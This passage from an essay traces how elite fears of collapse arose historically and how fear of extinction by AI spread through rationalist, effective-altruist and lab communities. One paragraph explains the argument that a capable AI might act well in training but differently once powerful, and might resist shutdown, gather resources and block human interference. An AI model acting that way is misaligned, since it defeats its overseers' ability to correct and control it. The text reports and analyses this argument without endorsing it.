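The result rests on only 42 conflicts in this version of the analysis, and on rough estimates of wealth. The map shows hardly any variation in Myanmar, for example, because the official data are so poor. But such errors would usually make a real effect harder to find, so they are not a strong reason to dismiss the result.

Neither study gives much support to fear of "the pitchforks". Levchin was describing a class conflict within one country, which Collier and Hoeffler's study tests more closely. Most of the wars in both studies also took place in countries far poorer than the United States. But these studies would not record a crowd burning down a mansion if no civil war followed, so they are much stronger evidence against a class war in California than against a brief outbreak of violence there.

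### Who prophesied the end in the Middle Ages?

Norman Cohn's *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957) is the classic argument that social distress produces prophecy. Cohn studied millenarian movements in Europe from the eleventh to the sixteenth century. Their followers expected God to destroy the present order and give the earth to the faithful. He found these movements mostly where trade and population were growing fast, such as Flanders, northern France and the Rhine valley. In his account, the followers were landless peasants, casual labourers, journeymen and beggars who had lost the protection of a village, a guild or a family.

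Cohn's argument is more about uprooting than poverty. A serf in a settled village might be as hungry as a weaver in a growing town, but he had neighbours, customary rights and a known place, and Cohn thought he was much less likely to follow a prophet. Inequality also played a part, because the new towns put rich merchants beside people with nothing. But on Cohn's account, a stable society could be very unequal and still have few such movements.

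His most famous case is Münster in northern Germany. In 1534 radical Anabaptists, a Protestant group that baptised adults, took over the city and declared that the rest of the world would soon perish. They abolished private ownership of money, and a former tailor, Jan of Leiden, made himself king. The local bishop besieged the city and retook it in 1535. The historian Karl-Heinz Kirchhoff examined the property records of Münster's Anabaptists and found that many had been quite prosperous. One of their leaders, Bernhard Knipperdolling, was a rich cloth merchant. So even in this case, misery can't explain why all of the followers joined.

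The political scientist Michael Barkun put more weight on catastrophe in *Disaster and the Millennium* (1974). He argued that millenarian movements arise when several disasters in a row destroy the world people know. The community also needs a prophecy that explains the disasters and a leader who can apply it. He thought this happened most easily in isolated rural communities whose members all lost the same things at once, whereas cities are too varied and usually have some part that still works.

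Barkun and Cohn disagree about towns, but both link outbreaks to disaster. Cohn noted that plagues, famines and sudden price rises preceded many of the outbreaks he studied. A famine can turn a settled villager into an uprooted labourer, so disaster may produce the condition that Cohn described. Barkun's explanation doesn't require a wide income gap, though, since a flood can ruin a village of equals. It can also account for prophets who were never poor but had lost something.

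Robert Lerner's research challenges the idea that prophecy comes from the desperate. In *The Powers of Prophecy* (1983), he traced one short text, the Cedar of Lebanon vision, through about four centuries of manuscripts. It first circulated around 1240, when Mongol armies were advancing into Europe, and foretold great upheavals followed by a time of peace and a single faith. Copyists later revised it to fit new events, including the fall of the crusader city of Tripoli in 1289. They wrote in Latin, and most were monks, friars and other educated clergy. Joachim of Fiore, the most influential prophet of the Middle Ages, was an abbot whose work popes encouraged.

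The surviving manuscripts exaggerate the role of secure and educated people, because the clergy did most of the writing. A labourer who expected the end of the world in 1250 would probably have left no record. Cohn's evidence is distorted too, since hostile chroniclers described many of his crowds and had reason to portray them as a rabble. Lerner's manuscripts show that secure and educated people wrote and passed on prophecies of upheaval for centuries, but they leave open whether poor people believed them too.

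The two accounts also explain different behaviour. Cohn asked why crowds left home, attacked priests or seized a city, believing the end had come, while Lerner asked who composed the prophecies and kept them in circulation. A monk could copy out the Cedar of Lebanon vision and carry on with his ordinary life. Uprooting may therefore explain why people act on a prophecy, even if it explains little about who writes one.

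Comfortable people were predicting upheaval long before the technology industry existed, and Silicon Valley's best-known doom narratives also come from educated people with a secure place in society. Their security is no reason to think they are insincere or must be secretly afraid of the poor.

### Armories and airships in the Gilded Age

The American Gilded Age, roughly the last three decades of the nineteenth century, is the closest historical match for fear of the pitchforks. Railways, steel and oil had created enormous fortunes, and employers could cut wages quickly when business was bad.

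In July 1877 the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad cut its workers' pay by 10%, and the workers stopped the trains at Martinsburg, West Virginia. The strike spread along the railways to several large cities. In Pittsburgh, militiamen fired into a crowd and killed about 20 people. The crowd then burned more than 100 locomotives and over 1,000 railway cars. Around 100 people died across the country before federal troops and state militias restored order.

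Wealthy Americans had read about the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that held the city for two months in 1871. Many thought they were seeing the start of another, and some paid for protection. New York's richest families, including the Astors and Vanderbilts, helped fund a fortress-like armory on Park Avenue for the Seventh Regiment, a militia unit full of their sons and employees. A Chicago businessmen's association bought cannon and a Gatling gun, an early machine gun, for the local militia. In 1887, a year after a bomb killed policemen at a labour rally in Haymarket Square, another group of Chicago businessmen gave the federal government land for an army base north of the city.

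These payments are good evidence of fear, though the Seventh Regiment had wanted a new building before the strike. Unlike people who buy bunkers, the businessmen expected to stay in New York and Chicago, and they paid to make the state stronger. Rushkoff's financiers, who were also afraid of other people, planned for a time when the state had gone and their own guards might turn on them. Doubt about whether institutions will last, which Osnos also noticed among his interviewees, explains this difference much better than a wide income gap does.

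Ignatius Donnelly, a former congressman from Minnesota, imagined the defeat of the rich in *Caesar's Column*, a best-selling novel published in 1890 and set in New York in 1988. A small oligarchy lives in luxury while everyone else is close to slavery. The oligarchs rely on a fleet of airships that can drop poison gas on a rebellious crowd. A secret workers' brotherhood bribes the fleet to change sides, and the revolution becomes a massacre. The brotherhood's leader, Caesar, has the corpses piled up and covered in cement as a monument. The hero escapes by airship to a colony in the mountains of Uganda and seals the way in.

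Donnelly's novel already contains almost every element of the story that Rushkoff heard in 2017, including the disloyal guards, the flight by air and the remote refuge. A prediction that the poor will rise up can come from someone who wants to help them. Donnelly became a leader of the People's Party, which campaigned for farmers and workers, and he wrote the novel to warn the rich to change course.

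Frederic Jaher's *Doubters and Dissenters* (1964) studies the people who predicted cataclysm in America between 1885 and 1918. They included Donnelly, the novelist Jack London, and the brothers Henry and Brooks Adams. Jaher found that they felt shut out of the new industrial society. The Adams brothers were rich and famous, but their family had produced two presidents, and railway owners and bankers now had more influence than they did. Brooks Adams published *The Law of Civilization and Decay* in 1895, two years after a financial panic had threatened the family's fortune.

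The great industrialists tended to be much more cheerful. Andrew Carnegie, who started work in a cotton mill and came to control a vast steel business, praised the American system in *Triumphant Democracy* in 1886. Three years later he argued that progress unavoidably brought great inequality and that the rich should give their fortunes away. He feared strikes, but he did not think the steel industry would destroy civilisation.

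Jaher's explanation fits today's technology elite badly, because the Adamses were losing status when they forecast disaster, whereas Altman, Amodei and Musk were gaining it. Jaher also selected writers who predicted a cataclysm and then found that they felt displaced. Many people who lost status in those years presumably wrote nothing gloomy, and without comparing the two groups, he couldn't show how much the loss of status contributed to the predictions.

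Turchin (2012), in *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010*, assembled a database of 1,590 riots, lynchings, terrorist attacks and similar events. He describes a fifty-year cycle of violence with peaks around 1870 and 1920, and *Caesar's Column* appeared between these peaks. A few spectacular events, such as the burning of the Pittsburgh railway yards, may have frightened people more than the total number of incidents did.

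### The savers who became survivalists

Survivalism began when America was much more equal than it is today. In the late 1960s the investment writer Harry Browne warned that the government would devalue the dollar, and gave seminars on how to survive a monetary collapse. Don Stephens, an architect, advised the audience on building and stocking a remote retreat. The word "survivalist" spread in the 1970s through newsletters and handbooks on food storage, guns and places to hide.

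The most successful author of this kind was Howard Ruff, a financial adviser whose *How to Prosper During the Coming Bad Years* (1979) sold millions of copies. Ruff told readers to buy gold and silver, store food and leave the big cities if they could. Following his advice took savings, so it was of little use to people living from one pay packet to the next.

These readers had good reason to worry about their savings. American inflation passed 13% in 1980. At that rate, $10,000 kept in cash buys only what about $8,850 would have bought a year earlier. Inflation can help people with debts, because they repay the same number of dollars when each dollar is worth less, but it was a particular threat to people with savings. That threat had nothing to do with a widening gap between them and the poor.

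Unrest is a more plausible cause than inequality, since the riots of the late 1960s were still a recent memory. But according to Turchin and Korotayev's figures, the number of American riots fell sharply after that peak, and Ruff's book came out about ten years after it, during an oil crisis and rapid inflation. This timing fits Barkun's idea that people look for an explanation of the end when their familiar world stops working, although an oil shortage is much milder than the disasters of the Middle Ages. Fear of nuclear war, which threatened rich and poor alike, also played a part.

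Book sales can't show how many readers believed a collapse was coming or did anything about it. The writers also made money from readers' alarm, and Ruff sold a newsletter as well as books.

### Luke Kemp and the curse of Goliath

Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, made a much broader case against inequality in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He uses the name Goliath for a society in which a few people dominate the rest, ultimately by force. Such societies developed where rulers could seize and store a resource like grain, control the best weapons, and stop people from leaving. He argues that their elites then compete for wealth and status, take more and more from everyone else, and make the society corrupt, divided and fragile. It then collapses after a drought, an epidemic or an invasion that a healthier society would survive.

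Kemp's argument resembles Turchin's, but he takes a more favourable view of collapse. He points out that skeletons from after the fall of the western Roman Empire tend to be taller than those from before it, which suggests better health. He thinks many ordinary people gained when the tax collectors disappeared. He doesn't expect ordinary people to gain from a collapse today, because they depend on global supply chains and modern states have nuclear weapons. He also counts AI among the dangers, which he blames on a small number of powerful companies and governments.

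If Kemp is right, the people in Silicon Valley who worry about collapse are worrying about something real but misunderstand their own part in it. Rushkoff makes a similar criticism, but Kemp bases his on five thousand years of history rather than on five men at a resort.

It is hard to link inequality to collapse because nearly every large state in history has been very unequal, including those that lasted for centuries and those that fell, even during their best years. Inequality could still make collapse more likely, but to show this a historian needs to compare more and less unequal societies that were otherwise alike. Such comparisons are difficult for the ancient world, where the evidence of inequality often comes from the sizes of houses and the contents of graves.

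Causation may also run from upheaval to inequality. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argued that mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague have been the main forces that reduced inequality. If he is right, a society that has just collapsed will be more equal than it was before, whether or not inequality caused the collapse.

According to Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, Hoyer and colleagues studied 168 historical crises, found that their consequences were largely unrelated to one another, and concluded that there is no typical crisis. Kemp may therefore be right that skeletons were taller after Rome fell, but that may not be what usually follows a collapse.

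Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos also recall a 2019 study in *Nature* that used a database covering thousands of years of history and found that complex societies developed before belief in moralising gods. The journal retracted it in 2021, after other researchers showed that most of the relevant data were missing and that the study had treated the gaps as evidence that the belief was absent. Using only the observed data reversed the result. Kemp's argument doesn't depend on that study, but any history on this scale requires similar decisions about what a missing record means, and could go wrong in the same way.

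### Has an elite feared its own invention before?

The historical evidence is much stronger for some of these links than for others. Fairly good evidence connects inequality between ethnic groups with civil war. Competition within the elite is a plausible cause of unrest, but few researchers have tried hard to prove the theory wrong. The evidence linking inequality to prophecy is weaker still. Medieval clergy and the savers of the 1970s expected disaster although a growing income gap had not hurt them, and many of the other cases followed disasters or financial losses.

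Inequality may affect what people fear more than whether they are afraid. In the Gilded Age, Americans imagined the poor marching on the rich, while in the 1970s they imagined worthless money and empty shops. An already anxious billionaire in a very unequal country might well imagine a crowd at his gate.

None of these cases involves a rising elite that fears its own invention. Carnegie was part of a rising elite, but he believed in steel. The Adams brothers feared industrial society but hadn't built it. Donnelly's oligarchs die partly because their own airships are used against them, but they are fictional and never foresee the attack.

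The nearest match is probably the physicists who built the atomic bomb. The bomb made them famous and brought their laboratories far more government money. In 1945 some of them founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn the public about nuclear weapons, and in 1947 the magazine put its Doomsday Clock on the cover, set at seven minutes to midnight. They were afraid because they knew what the bomb could do. A growing gap between rich and poor can't explain their fear, since incomes in the United States had become much more equal during the 1940s.

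The comparison is imperfect, because the physicists warned about a weapon that had already destroyed two cities, whereas superintelligence is still hypothetical. The government also owned the bomb, so the physicists had no shares in it to protect or promote. But they are a clear example of people who gained status from a technology and sincerely feared it, and their fear can be explained without inequality or a loss of status.

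## How did the fear of extinction by AI spread among the people who build it?

For about fifty years, the fear of superintelligence spread as an argument, through essays, mailing lists and books, while AI systems were far too weak to threaten anyone. Unlike the physicists who had built the atomic bomb, the people who worried about superintelligence had no disaster to point to. By September 2026, senior staff at leading AI companies were voicing this fear in public.

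### Good's argument and the optimists who took it up

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, voiced an early version of this fear in 1960. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes his warning that as machines grew more efficient, "the catastrophe […] of the dominance of the machine" would come nearer. He thought machines could overcome some of their designers' limitations, so the designers might lose control of them.

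In a 1965 paper, the British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design an even better machine, because designing machines is itself an intellectual task. That machine could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

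Good was hopeful at the time, and began his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building this machine early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

Enthusiasts formed the first real community around Good's idea. In 1988 the philosopher Max More co-founded *Extropy*, a magazine for people who hoped that technology would let them live indefinitely, enhance their minds and settle space. The Extropians started an email list in 1991. Its contributors included Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, and Nick Bostrom, then a graduate student. Most people on the list looked forward to superintelligence, and they took it seriously when few AI researchers did.

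Bill Joy's essay in *Wired* in 2000 brought the danger to a much larger audience. Joy also got his forecasts from optimists. A conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec convinced him that intelligent robots might arrive within decades, and he concluded that scientists should give up some lines of research. Kurzweil and Max More rejected this proposal. Joy was famous, but he didn't build an organisation to carry on the work, and his warning had little lasting effect on the industry.

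### The argument that persuaded people

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others developed Good's argument roughly as follows. Humans dominate other animals because of their intelligence, and no known law of nature prevents a machine from having much more of it. A highly intelligent machine need not share human values, because being good at achieving goals doesn't determine which goals one has. Developers can't reliably give it the right goals, since they train it by rewarding behaviour that looks good, and a system might behave well in training but differently once it has more power. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system stays switched on, acquires resources and prevents people from interfering. A system far more capable than its makers might succeed in all this, leaving them no chance to correct their mistake. They therefore need to solve the problem before they build the system, and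 nobody yet knows how.

The argument doesn't depend on the machine being conscious. Critics can still reject several of its steps, as LeCun does when he predicts gradual improvement.

### From a small institute to a bestseller

In 2000 Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute in Atlanta to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. He then believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. Within a few years he had decided that he was wrong and that such a mind would probably be lethal unless its makers knew how to control its goals. Singal calls him the godfather of the "doomer" camp. The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

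Yudkowsky spent much of the next decade teaching people how to think. He wrote hundreds of blog posts about probability, bias and AI. In 2009 he launched LessWrong, a discussion site that became the centre of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason better and hold more accurate beliefs. He also wrote a very long Harry Potter story in which Harry thinks like a scientist. In a 2013 survey, about a quarter of LessWrong's users said the story had brought them to the site. So many readers came for something other than AI and encountered the argument about extinction later.

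The institute also connected believers with investors. Its annual conference, which it started with Kurzweil and Peter Thiel in 2006, helped Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg meet Thiel in 2010, when they were founding DeepMind in London. Thiel became one of the company's first backers. In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old and had nothing to sell, Legg told LessWrong readers that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century.

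Bostrom made the argument respectable outside these circles. He had become a professor at Oxford, and his *Superintelligence* (2014) used the careful style of academic philosophy to set out the possible routes to such a machine and the ways of controlling it. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman recommended it in a February 2015 blog post, where he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

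### Why did frightened people found laboratories?

Altman then proposed building AI in a May 2015 email to Musk, which Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made public. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether people could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost certainly no. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before.

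OpenAI opened that December with Musk and Altman as its chairmen. In 2016 Musk told his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that it would be very bad news if the company won. The following year Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other founders, wrote to Musk about his wish to control OpenAI. They agreed that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", but pointed out that the structure Musk wanted would allow Musk to create one too.

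These emails are better evidence of sincere fear than a press release, because the people who wrote them didn't expect the public to read them. But Altman wanted Musk's money and knew what Musk was afraid of, so he had reason to stress the danger and the rivalry with Google. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that the "doomer" canon inspired Altman to found OpenAI. His blog post supports this, since he published it three months before the email, but ambition could have played as large a part.

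In late 2020 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly because they doubted its leaders would handle the danger well, and founded Anthropic. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, after failing to remove Altman.

The reasoning is the same in each case. A founder who believes that superintelligence is coming anyway, and that the current leader can't be trusted with it, will conclude that he should build it first. His new company then gives the others another competitor to worry about. A founder can sincerely reason this way and still help create the race he feared. The chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* describes the same tension among donors, some of whom have supported highly capable AI at leading laboratories as part of an effort to make it safe.

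### From private worry to public statement

For most of the 2010s, a researcher who talked about extinction at a mainstream AI conference risked looking foolish. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern neural networks. No major laboratory paused. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, declared in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it.

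The second text was much less demanding, since it named no policy and required no company to stop anything. This probably helps explain why the heads of three rival laboratories could agree to it. Their signatures therefore show that they were willing to call extinction a serious risk, but not what they would give up to reduce it.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Much of what followed in 2026 came from inside the AI companies.

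In July, staff and leaders of several laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, according to insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. The statement said that society might need the option to buy time to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. This was a cautious request, because someone could support having the ability to slow down without thinking that anyone needed to do so yet.

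Coxon was much blunter when he resigned on 8 September. In the posts that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary. He also thought the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement between American laboratories more likely. The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) wrongly credits him with three years at Anthropic; he had spent most of that time at OpenAI. He worked on pretraining at both companies, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, so he was helping to make models more powerful rather than studying their safety.

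Hubinger's reply was more measured than many reports suggest. He gave an estimate of more than 10%, but he also wrote that the risk from present models was low. He worried about a superintelligence that might arise when AI systems improve themselves, as Good had argued in 1965. He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning such a system and wasn't clearly on track to find one. The next day Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", according to Prospect.

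In an essay published on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei argued for placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the speed of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for its competitors, but the other two depended on people outside the company.

Philip Ball asks in Prospect why Coxon's posts had such an impact when their claims were not new. He suggests that the public is growing uneasy about AI and that journalists assume the people who make a technology must understand it best. Newspapers can also report a resignation more easily than a decades-old argument, because a resignation is an event.

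### How people enter the field

The history so far covers a few dozen well-known people. The idea spread among ordinary employees more through student groups, courses and friendships.

Much of this activity comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. Some effective altruists are also longtermists, who think the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. For a longtermist, extinction is especially bad because it would also prevent all later generations. The movement's career advice service, 80,000 Hours, has for years recommended work on AI risk.

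Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has tried to measure what draws people into the field. It mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Asya writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that in 2023 her team there asked 329 people who were working, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks to name the four greatest influences on their careers.

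| Influence | Share who named it | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% | 12 |

More people named a university group than named the writing of Yudkowsky and Bostrom combined. Overall, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

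The survey was partly meant to evaluate the funder's grants, and its respondents included early-career people whom the team considered promising. It was therefore likely to miss someone who read *Superintelligence* on their own, took a job at Google and never attended a conference. It also asked about careers, so someone already worried could name a student group because it led to a job.

Asya's collection of personal stories shows the order of events more clearly. Someone handed Marius a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he later founded Apollo, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Gabe received a book about existential risk when he started at Harvard and joined a group of seven to ten students who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss the subject. Several people later convinced him to join OpenAI. Max planned to spend three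 days in the San Francisco Bay Area but stayed for six weeks and got an internship at Redwood, a research organisation in Berkeley.

These contacts can be very close. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and also advised Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic. Berkeley still has a dense network of shared houses and offices, including Constellation, a centre that hosts many AI safety organisations.

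Living and working together gives people time to examine an argument properly, which a conference panel rarely does. It can also make disagreement harder, because a person who stops believing may lose colleagues, friends and housemates at once. Either way, if ten housemates all give a p(doom) of 20%, their estimates are not independent, since they have probably heard the same arguments from one another.

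### Who paid?

Private donors and investors supplied nearly all the money in the early years. The sums below don't include everything they gave, and some were investments meant to make a profit.

| Source of the money | Recipient | Sum | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | Singularity Institute | over $1 million, from 2006 | donations |
| Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million, 2015 | donation |
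| Elon Musk | OpenAI | under $45 million, by OpenAI's account | donations |
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million, 2017 | grant |
| Jaan Tallinn and others | Anthropic | $124 million, 2021 | investment |
| Sam Bankman-Fried's companies | Anthropic | about $500 million, 2022 | investment |
| Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team | courses, fellowships, student groups and events | over $150 million, 2025 | grants |

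Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the clearest example of a donor who was convinced of the danger before he gave money. He read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, arranged to meet him, and then helped found research centres on existential risk in Cambridge and Massachusetts. Musk also voiced his fear before making his large donations. So money doesn't seem to have caused these men's fear, although it let many other people make a career of it.

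In one year, the capacity-building team gave away fifteen times what Musk gave the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Asya says the team now focuses mostly on AI and has eleven staff, a third of the people who make AI grants at Coefficient Giving. She defends this spending by arguing that if you persuade one equally talented friend to spend a career on the problem, you nearly double what you could have achieved alone. The same argument gives everyone in the field a reason to recruit, and it assumes that the field is right about the danger.

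Donors can also pay for arguments. In 2022 the Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would change or inform its views on the future of AI. After his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in a huge fraud, Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that the winners would probably never receive the money. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 and awarded a total of $225,000 to six entries, according to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

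The funder did not reward only essays that agreed with it. One of the six winners argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon. Another put the chance that an AI would deceive its makers by default at under 1%. But rewarding a sceptical essay is much easier than changing a grant budget, and spending on AI risk has continued to grow.

### Ahmed's study of the community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) examines how four parts of the field support one another: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. It concludes that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what is true.

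In their account, a student worried about the ethics of technology joins a campus group, reads the recommended books and finds the forums. Career advice on the forums leads to a job at an AI company. The new employee reads and discusses research on the same forums in the evenings, and the forecasts and papers that appear there help convince the next student. As members move into companies, universities and policy organisations, they take the community's assumptions with them.

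*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights two weaknesses that Ahmed's study found. The community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and its close networks and shared jargon could lead to a monoculture in which everyone makes the same mistake. *Epistemic Norms* proposes rules to make the community's claims easier for outsiders to check.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also found this separation in a network of more than 6,000 papers. Researchers on AI safety mostly stay within their own group, as do researchers on AI ethics, who concentrate on present harms such as discrimination. Only fragile links connect the two. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds that people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's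 strengths along with its faults. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruists' work on AI safety with their work on tropical diseases and cultured meat. In all three fields, claims to technical expertise helped the movement justify its choices, so people who fear extinction aren't the only ones who rely on such claims.

AI safety specialists can disagree with one another even though their field is separate from others. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 of them how a catastrophe might happen and what would prevent it, and told them to rely on their own view of the world rather than defer to anyone else's. Their answers differed more than an outsider might expect. The sample is small, but a real monoculture should have produced more uniform answers.

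The larger limitation of Ahmed's study is that it has no comparison group. Climate scientists and cancer researchers also have conferences, fellowships, prizes and jargon, and recruit students who already care about the problem. The loop explains how the AI safety community grew and kept its members, but it would work in much the same way whether the community's central claim were true or false.

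### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a more ambitious explanation, that these groups share a common ancestor. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance humans with technology, singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and cosmists, like extropians, hope that intelligent life will spread through space. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, presents the thesis as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

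Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements share members, donors and ideals that go back to twentieth-century eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a leading British eugenicist. In their account, the hope of improving humanity by selective breeding became a hope of replacing it with something better through technology. They argue that the promise of paradise and the threat of extinction both make AGI seem supremely important and draw attention away from the people AI already harms.

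Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote to the Extropian mailing list, and Thiel, Musk and Tallinn funded several of the organisations involved, which supports the claim about shared membership. Torres goes further in a passage quoted by Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break*, claiming that the race to build AGI "directly emerged" from the TESCREAL movement and was at first about utopia rather than profit. The OpenAI emails only partly support this. They show that the founders had motives other than money, but the motive the founders discuss most is fear of what a rival would do.

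Ozy Brennan replied with *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that Silicon Valley's arguments about AI rest on assumptions that outsiders may not notice. Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen both believe that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent life should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look remarkably alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections.

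But Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths that AI could have prevented. Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs as if they accepted them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked that he had apparently been in league with the cosmists without ever meeting one.

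This reply seriously weakens the thesis as an explanation of fear. If the same ancestry produced both Yudkowsky and Andreessen, it can't explain why one is terrified and the other delighted, though it may explain why both consider AI the most important subject in the world.

Hinton and Bengio are a different problem for the thesis, because both had spent decades building neural networks and neither came to the subject through the Extropians, LessWrong or effective altruism. Hinton said in 2023 that recent language models had persuaded him digital systems might learn better than brains, partly because thousands of copies of one model can share what each has learned. Bengio described a similar change of mind after he saw what ChatGPT could do. Both knew about the older arguments, and Bostrom's book was already famous, but those arguments hadn't alarmed them much before they saw the new systems.

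Gebru and Torres could fairly answer that their paper is about why companies are racing to build AGI, not why Hinton is afraid of it. Globaia's notes on the paper make the same distinction, and add that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. That makes the thesis easier to defend, but critics can't use it to show that everyone who fears extinction inherited the fear from the Extropians. Wiener and Good had raised the danger more than twenty years before *Extropy* appeared.

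### Persuasion or selection?

Fear of extinction can become widespread in an AI laboratory through persuasion or selection. Employees may become frightened because of what they read or see, or people who are already frightened may be more likely to join and stay.

Selection can have a large effect even if nobody changes their mind. Imagine 10,000 computer science students, of whom 500 already fear extinction by AI. Suppose 20% of the worried students go into AI safety because it seems urgent, but only 0.2% of the others do. The field gains 100 worried people and 19 unworried ones. About 84% of the newcomers are worried, compared with 5% of the students they came from.

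The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport makes this kind of argument in a *New York Times* column that Singal quotes. He thinks AI leaders' talk of apocalypse reflects "how Rationalists always think about A.I." rather than secret evidence, because so many of them come from that community. He points out that American AI leaders with few links to rationalism tend to sound calmer.

Some of Asya's stories fit this view. Max decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for its arrival to go well. Adam had thought from an early age that a superintelligence would be frightening. Ryan read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story at school. The student groups and workshops gave these people colleagues and jobs, but at least part of their concern came earlier.

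Other stories look more like persuasion. Catherine joined an effective altruism group at Oxford and argued with friends there about AI safety until the subject interested her. Aric left a 2022 workshop convinced that AI safety was very important, although he doubted the theoretical research that some AI safety supporters favoured. Even Adam had assumed that superintelligence would not arrive in his lifetime, but as language models improved, he became convinced that the problem was urgent.

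Coxon's comparison of his two employers suggests that selection also contributes to differences between companies. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized" what is at stake, whereas people at Anthropic understand it well. Both companies have very powerful models, so access to evidence can't easily explain the difference. More likely, worried people left OpenAI for Anthropic, as Amodei's group did in 2020 and the safety researcher Jan Leike did in 2024. This is one man's impression, and he had spent only four months at Anthropic.

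In 2018 Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. All three understood the technology as well as anyone, and none of them owed his career to the AI safety community. Hinton and Bengio are now alarmed about the risk of extinction, while LeCun isn't. So people can come to fear AI without being part of rationalist circles, and people with similar expertise can reach different conclusions about the danger.

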